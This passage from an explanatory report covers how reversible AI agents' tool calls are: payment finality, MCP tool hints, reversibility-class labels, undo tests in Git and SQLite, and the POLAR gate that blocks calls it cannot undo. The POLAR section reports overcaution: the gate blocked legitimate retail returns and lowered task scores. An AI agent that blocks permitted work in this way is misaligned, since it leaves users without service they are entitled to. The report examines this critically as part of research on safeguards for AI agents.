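Instant payments are also final. FedNow and RTP, the two US instant payment networks, complete a transfer in seconds, which leaves almost no time to cancel. The sender's bank can ask for the money back through a standard message, but the recipient doesn't have to agree. In the UK, banks must usually reimburse fraud victims who were tricked into sending such a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, but the transfer itself isn't reversed. The rule doesn't cover a transfer sent to the wrong account because an agent mistyped the number.

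#### Stablecoin payments with x402

Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. Coinbase released a protocol for this in 2025 called x402, after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". In its basic form, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent requests something from a web service, for example a weather forecast.
2. The service replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
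3. The agent's software signs an authorization for that amount and repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. The service, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and submits the authorization to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which moves the tokens.
5. The service returns the forecast.

x402 payments commonly use USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A USDC payment authorization contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, a deadline and a random number called a nonce. The token's program accepts each nonce from a payer only once, so submitting the same authorization twice doesn't transfer the money twice.

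USDC also lets the payer cancel an authorization that nobody has used yet. This resembles a void, except that the payer controls it. The service usually submits the authorization within seconds, so the cancellation will often arrive too late.

No call lets the payer reverse the transfer. Returning the tokens takes a new transfer, which only the seller can sign. Circle, the company behind USDC, can freeze an address, which stops the tokens there from moving but doesn't return them to the payer. The original protocol has no refund call, so the agent has to contact the seller outside the protocol to ask for a refund.

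| Payment | Can the payer reverse it without the recipient's consent? |
|---|---|
| Card | Sometimes, through a dispute that the bank accepts |
| ACH transfer | For certain errors within five banking days, if the money is still there |
| European direct debit | Yes, within eight weeks |
| Wire transfer | No |
| FedNow or RTP | No |
| USDC through x402 | Only before anyone uses the signed authorization |

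### Does a refund or a correction count as undoing?

Researchers classify the same actions differently. Lyu and colleagues treat external email as irreversible, while Zhai and colleagues call it compensable. Zhai and colleagues classify settled payments as irreversible. That fits a wire transfer or a USDC payment, but shops routinely refund settled card payments, which makes those payments compensable by Zhai and colleagues' own definition.

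Compensation can reasonably be counted as a form of undoing. Garcia-Molina and Salem write that a compensating transaction undoes a step "from a semantic point of view". A customer who gets $100 back generally considers the matter settled, even though the statement shows two entries. Even inside a database, an undo often leaves the state slightly different from the original, and hardly anyone minds. If an agent treated every refundable payment as irreversible, it would have to ask for approval as often for a $5 card purchase as for a $50,000 wire transfer.

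The objection to the word "undo" is that it hides costs, and often who bears them. In the $100 refund, the customer gets everything back and the seller bears the cost. Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent takes a compensable action and the user then changes the instructions so that they conflict with it, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof follows directly from their definitions, but it shows why compensable actions need their own class. A better model can't remove the cancellation fee, but a better tool might avoid it, for example by holding a booking for an hour before paying.

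Both views agree on what happened and differ in which effects they count.

| Effect | After a $100 charge and a full refund |
|---|---|
| The customer's final balance | Restored |
| The seller's final balance | $3.20 lower |
| The customer's use of the money | Lost for several days |
| The payment history | Two extra entries |
| What the customer knows | The shop made a mistake |

Someone who counts only the first row can call the charge undone, but if the second row also counts, the processor must return the fee too. Counting the last row rules out an exact undo for any payment the customer noticed.

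Under the definition that Zhai and colleagues use, an action is compensable if a further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. A flight that costs $50 to cancel is compensable for a user who would accept the fee, but irreversible for one whose instructions were to spend nothing. The result doesn't have to be acceptable to the airline, the seller or the person who received the email.

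For messages, the particular case matters even more, because the effects of the same `send_email` call can be easy or impossible to repair. If an agent gives a client the wrong time for a meeting, a correction sent the day before repairs nearly everything, but it helps little once the client has shown up at the wrong time.

If the agent emails a password to the wrong person, sending a correction doesn't help, but changing the password makes the emailed one useless. The change has to come before anyone uses the old password, and a log of recent sign-ins can show whether it did. If the agent sends a patient's medical record to the wrong person, the user can't invalidate it in the same way. The user can ask the recipient to delete the email but can't check that every copy is gone, and the recipient still knows the diagnosis.

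## How well tools can be sorted in advance

The damage from a mistaken `send_email` call depends on the message, because a correction repairs some mistakes but not others. But software that supervises an agent has to decide before a call runs whether to stop it, sometimes with little more than the tool's name and description. Several groups have therefore tried to label tools in advance.

### What tools declare about themselves

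MCP, the standard through which many agents discover and use tools, lets a tool's maker attach four yes-or-no hints about its effects. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, explains them in a blog post from March:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | True |
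| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

By default, clients (the programs that run agents) should treat a tool without hints as one that may delete data and reach the outside world. Many toolmakers leave the hints out, and not every client applies these defaults.

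The hints can also be false, since a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from a server they don't trust.

None of MCP's four tool hints shows whether an agent can undo a call. `send_email` only adds a message, so its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, yet nobody can unsend the email. A tool that replaces text in a file is destructive by MCP's definition, but the agent can usually reverse the edit from the call's arguments.

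`idempotentHint` comes closest to the injectivity test, but MCP uses it to indicate whether a client can safely retry a failed call. A value of `true` marks a tool as idempotent and therefore safe to retry, but an agent usually can't undo an idempotent call from its arguments. Exceptions include some tools that refuse a repeated call, such as `rmdir`.

The hints also can't record which call restores an item or how long the item stays restorable. Moving a message to the trash for 30 days and deleting it permanently could both get the same four values. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a March 2026 proposal for a `reversibleHint` that would separate these two cases. The hint would still be only a yes or a no, so an agent would have to learn about `messages.untrash` and the 30 days from somewhere else. The annotation that Perera and colleagues propose would name the reversing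 tool but not the time limit. A tool's maker can already record both in the free-form `_meta` field, but ordinary clients ignore entries they don't recognize.

Hints are also limited because they are set per tool, not per call. A shell tool gets one set of hints for both `ls` and `rm -r`. An upload tool for Amazon S3 gets one set for all buckets, although an overwrite can be undone only in buckets with versioning. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists as an open question whether hints should be able to change between calls. If they could, a server might report before an upload whether the bucket keeps old versions.

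Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change to the hints in its latest specification, dated July 28, but another change makes `idempotentHint` more important. If the connection breaks while a client is waiting for a response, the client can no longer resume where it left off and has to send the request again as a new one. Resending a `create_ticket` request can create a duplicate ticket.

### Reversibility Classes

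*Revisable by Design*, by Zhai and colleagues, uses three classes: reversible, compensable and irreversible. These are closer to what an agent needs than MCP's hints, but their definitions don't specify who must be able to carry out the restoring or compensating action.

Waghmare and Sufi make that part of the definition. They used their five-level scheme, Reversibility Classes, to label 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, including tools for Git, databases, payments and web browsing.

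| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state, if no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
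| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R3 covers cases that the three-way scheme leaves unclear. Railway's soft-deleted volumes belong in R3 because the restore link goes to an administrator's inbox, where the agent can't open it. But R3 also includes any change to access rights or credentials, even one the agent could reverse with a single call. The class therefore mixes how hard a change is to undo with how serious it is.

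Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. The share of actual changes that are irreversible may be lower, because a tool's basic label reflects the most far-reaching thing it can do, and only some tools have extra rules that lower the class for safer arguments. For example, `write_query`, which runs any SQL command that changes a SQLite database, is in R4, although many of the calls an agent makes with it would be easy to reverse with a saved copy of the old values.

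R1 also doesn't distinguish calls that need a saved value from calls that an agent can undo from their arguments. Read literally, it would require saving the old stock figure even for `add_stock`.

Registry entries can hold information that MCP's hints can't, including a compensating action and a time limit for undoing. A company can also lower a tool's class if its software saves the current state before each call. The company has to specify what the software saves, how to restore it and how long the copy is kept. The software must confirm before each call that it has made the copy, or the stricter class applies. A copy can't lower the class of a call that sends information to outsiders.

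The classifier itself only checks for the confirmation. It doesn't make the copy or find out whether the copy is complete.

#### Comparing the labels with the hints

Waghmare and Sufi translated MCP's hints into their classes to see how much information the hints contain. They put any tool marked read-only in R0 and any other tool that deals with outside parties in R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones went into R3 and ones that only add things went into R1. No combination of hints leads to R2, because no hint concerns compensation.

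Of the 536 tools, 481 had usable hints. The translated hints matched the registry's label for 363 of these tools and differed for 118, about a quarter. Where they differed, the hints gave a stricter class than the registry for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33.

The hints and the registry agree mostly on tools that only read. They match on 280 of the 303 comparable read-only tools (R0), but on only 83 of the 178 that have an effect. So the hints separate reading from writing fairly well, but are a poor guide to whether an agent can undo a write. The hints mark ten tools as read-only that the registry labels irreversible, and a client that trusts the hints might run those tools without asking anyone.

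If a client asked for approval for tools at R2 or above, switching from hints to registry labels would make it start asking about 20 tools and stop asking about 41.

These numbers don't show whether the registry or the hints are right when the two differ. The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. They also devised the translation, and the designers of the hints never meant them to measure recoverability.

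#### How the labels held up in review

Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools. There wasn't enough evidence to rate two, both payment tools. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

| Registry label | Rated tools | Same rating in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
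| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The labels were reliable at the two ends of the scale but not in the middle. Only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that label. Fifteen moved to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The scheme lets an agent make changes with restorable tools before telling the user, so these mistakes matter more than the overall match rate suggests.

The 51% agreement rate is lower than it would be for the whole registry because the sample includes every tool in R1 and R2 but only about a tenth of those in R0. Weighting each class by its true size raises the rate to about 74%.

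Neither figure measures accuracy. For 139 of the 148 ratings, an AI model proposed the class and Sufi approved the proposals in batches. No independent person rated the same tools, so nobody knows how often two people applying the scheme would agree. Some differences came from how terms were defined, such as whether a change still counts as restorable if an outsider might have noticed it.

### Testing the undo commands

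A label such as "restorable" can be checked by running the call, running the undo and comparing the state. Waghmare and Sufi did this for six Git and SQLite tools that together cover all five classes. They ran 16 scenarios with two texts each, and got the same results when they repeated them all.

The registry puts `git_commit` in R1. A commit saves the changes a developer has selected, or "staged", as a new version of the project. The documented way to undo it is a soft reset, which moves the branch back to the previous commit without changing the files or the staged changes. In the ordinary case, the reset restored everything the test measured.

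The soft reset failed to undo a commit that completed a merge. While a developer is combining two branches, Git keeps a few small marker files that record which branch is being merged. Committing removes them, and the soft reset doesn't restore them. The project's files look right afterwards, but Git has no record that a merge was in progress. If the agent commits again, Git records an ordinary change with no link to the other branch.

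This action can be reversed in each situation, but no single undo works in all of them. The call's arguments are the same whether or not a merge is pending. The missing information survives in the merge commit, which lists both of the versions it combined, so an agent that looked at the commit before resetting could set the merge up again. The test shows only that the documented undo doesn't do this.

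Another tool, `git_reset`, removes changes from the staging area. If a developer stages a file and then keeps editing it, an agent can't undo a reset by staging the file again, because Git would stage the newer text. The undo works if the staged and current versions were the same before the reset.

`create_table` is in R2 because SQLite's automatic numbering leaves an internal table behind. Dropping a new table that didn't use automatic numbering restored the database's contents.

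#### Closing a browser tab

Some results depended on software that the tool's maker doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back by reopening it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three browsers lost unsaved text in an editor with formatting. All three restored the draft if the page had saved it in the browser at every change.

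The registry puts `browser_close` in R3, but the reviewer chose R4. Neither label can be right for every page. The comparison between browsers is less certain, because the Safari tests used the normal desktop program, while the tests of other browsers ran under automation without a visible window.

### When someone else has changed the data

An undo should not restore the exact state from before the call if someone else has changed that state since. For example, restoring a flight's saved seat count would erase a booking another customer made in the meantime.

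Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes edited it too, and the test software then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Put back a saved copy of the whole file.
- Put back the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit.
- Use a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

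| Later edit by someone else | Saved copy | Copy only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Makes no change | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Makes no change | Makes no change |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. Making no change leaves the agent's mistake in place, but a person can then decide what to keep.

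In the database tests, an agent created a table, someone else inserted a row, and the undo dropped the table, deleting that person's row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that compared only the state before the call with the state after the undo would have reported success. A guard that first looked for new rows blocked the drop and preserved the row.

The Git undo command had a related problem. It resets the branch to `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest one. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, the reset removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In the test, the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking that the latest commit is still the agent's before resetting prevents this mistake.

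An undo for a changed database value can check the current value first, as with JSON Patch. Waghmare and Sufi tested SQL updates that did this. The updates restored the old value when nobody had touched the row or when someone had edited a different row. If someone had changed the same value, the condition matched nothing and the newer value stayed. But if an agent raises a price from 400 to 500, and a colleague changes it to 450 and then deliberately back to 500, the check passes and the undo overwrites the colleague's decision.

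In all these tests, the second writer finished before the undo began. A colleague who saves a file between the guard's check and the restore could still lose work. The tests also used small, artificial examples chosen to probe particular claims, so they can't show how often an undo would fail in ordinary use.

### Blocking calls that have no way back

Software can look for a way to undo each call before making it and block the call if it finds none, instead of labelling tools and leaving the decision to each client. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, using a list of ways to reverse each tool's effects that was written by hand for each type of business. In CoAgent, a language model writes the inverses.

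Each entry in POLAR's list belongs to one of five tiers. The weight *w*, at most 1, reflects how confident the list's author is in the entry.

| Tier | Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | None in the airline list | *w* |
| T2 | The tool can undo itself while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails |
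| T3 | Another action makes up for most of it | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The call uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches someone outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

T1 and T2 correspond to Zhai and colleagues' reversible class, T3 to their compensable class, and T4 and T5 to their irreversible class. The airline list has no T1 entries because a booking made after a cancellation gets a new reservation number. Likewise, an agent can't fully restore a deleted AWS role because the recreated role gets a new ID.

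POLAR works backwards from the proposed calls to assemble a series of undo steps, and gives the series the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks anything that scores below 0.80. If one step scores 0.99 and another is a compensation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the compensation scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and so does the series. Adding an email would lower the series' score to 0.

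Scoring a series by its least reversible step prevents safe steps from making up for an irreversible one. But ten compensations that each incur a fee can then score the same as one. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between series that have already passed.

The cutoff matters most for airlines. In one set of logged decisions, among the airline cases where POLAR had found any candidate compensations, at least one candidate passed at 0.80 in only 37% of cases. At 0.50, at least one passed in every case. Choosing 0.80 is therefore largely a decision about how costly a compensation may be.

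The list records which tool undoes which, but POLAR doesn't run the undo or work out the complete state after the call. To reverse a change in the number of bags, for example, the agent needs the old number, and the entry doesn't include where to get it. Kang and colleagues describe the series as a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof that it would succeed.

#### What happened to task scores

Kang and colleagues tried the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Perera and colleagues also used. They tested six language models in three types of business, with 150 runs for each combination, and compared the average task score with and without POLAR. A score of 1 means complete success.

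| Business | Models that scored higher | Models that scored lower | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | 2 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 | 5 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 | 2 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

Scores rose with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations, and one telecom result was unchanged to three decimal places. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models improved, while the two strongest did worse. None of the six was among the leading models by late 2026, so the results give little reason to expect gains in leading models.

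Some of the small differences are unreliable because many runs for two of the models ended in technical errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that both versions completed, the one gain in retail disappeared.

A plausible explanation for the retail losses is that POLAR blocked the correct call when customers asked to return items. The call it blocked most often in retail was `return_delivered_order_items`, which it treated as an irreversible effect on the outside world. A return undoes a purchase, but POLAR blocked it because the return itself could not be undone.

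Even where scores rose, they don't show that POLAR prevented harm, because they measure whether the agent completed its task correctly. A weak agent that often makes the wrong booking may score higher if its bookings are blocked, whether or not they were dangerous. Nobody labelled the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked in these experiments as harmful or legitimate.

One of the paper's tests supports this reading. Kang and colleagues ran the airline tasks with only T1 entries allowed. The airline list has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every call that would change anything. The tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list in the same series of tests. That difference is well within the margin of error, so searching for a way to undo calls may have added nothing over simply blocking them.

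### How often agents make irreversible calls

The share of tools that are irreversible doesn't show how often agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates this from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude classified each call, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

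This figure can't be used to check the 21.5% of tools in R4, because it is a share of calls, not tools. Suppose only one of an agent's five tools, `send_email`, is irreversible, and the agent uses it in one of every 125 calls. Then 20% of its tools and 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

The two figures also come from different kinds of judgment. Waghmare and Sufi usually rate a tool by the worst it can do, so `write_query` counts as irreversible even if an agent only uses it to correct typos. Claude judged individual calls in the context of the conversation. The tools differ too, since the registry covers 20 chosen MCP servers and the sample includes whatever tools customers connected.

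The low share of irreversible calls partly reflects what people used agents for in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task. Because Anthropic sampled calls and not tasks, a long coding task counts for more than a short task that ends in a payment. If an agent edits files 200 times and sends one irreversible email, only about 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but the task as a whole can't be fully undone.

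Claude also saw only what customers sent to the API. An upload to a storage bucket looks the same whether or not the bucket keeps old versions, and the text of a database command doesn't show which other rows a cascade will delete. Some of the calls may have been simulations, so Claude could also have judged a call irreversible when it had no real effect. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place.
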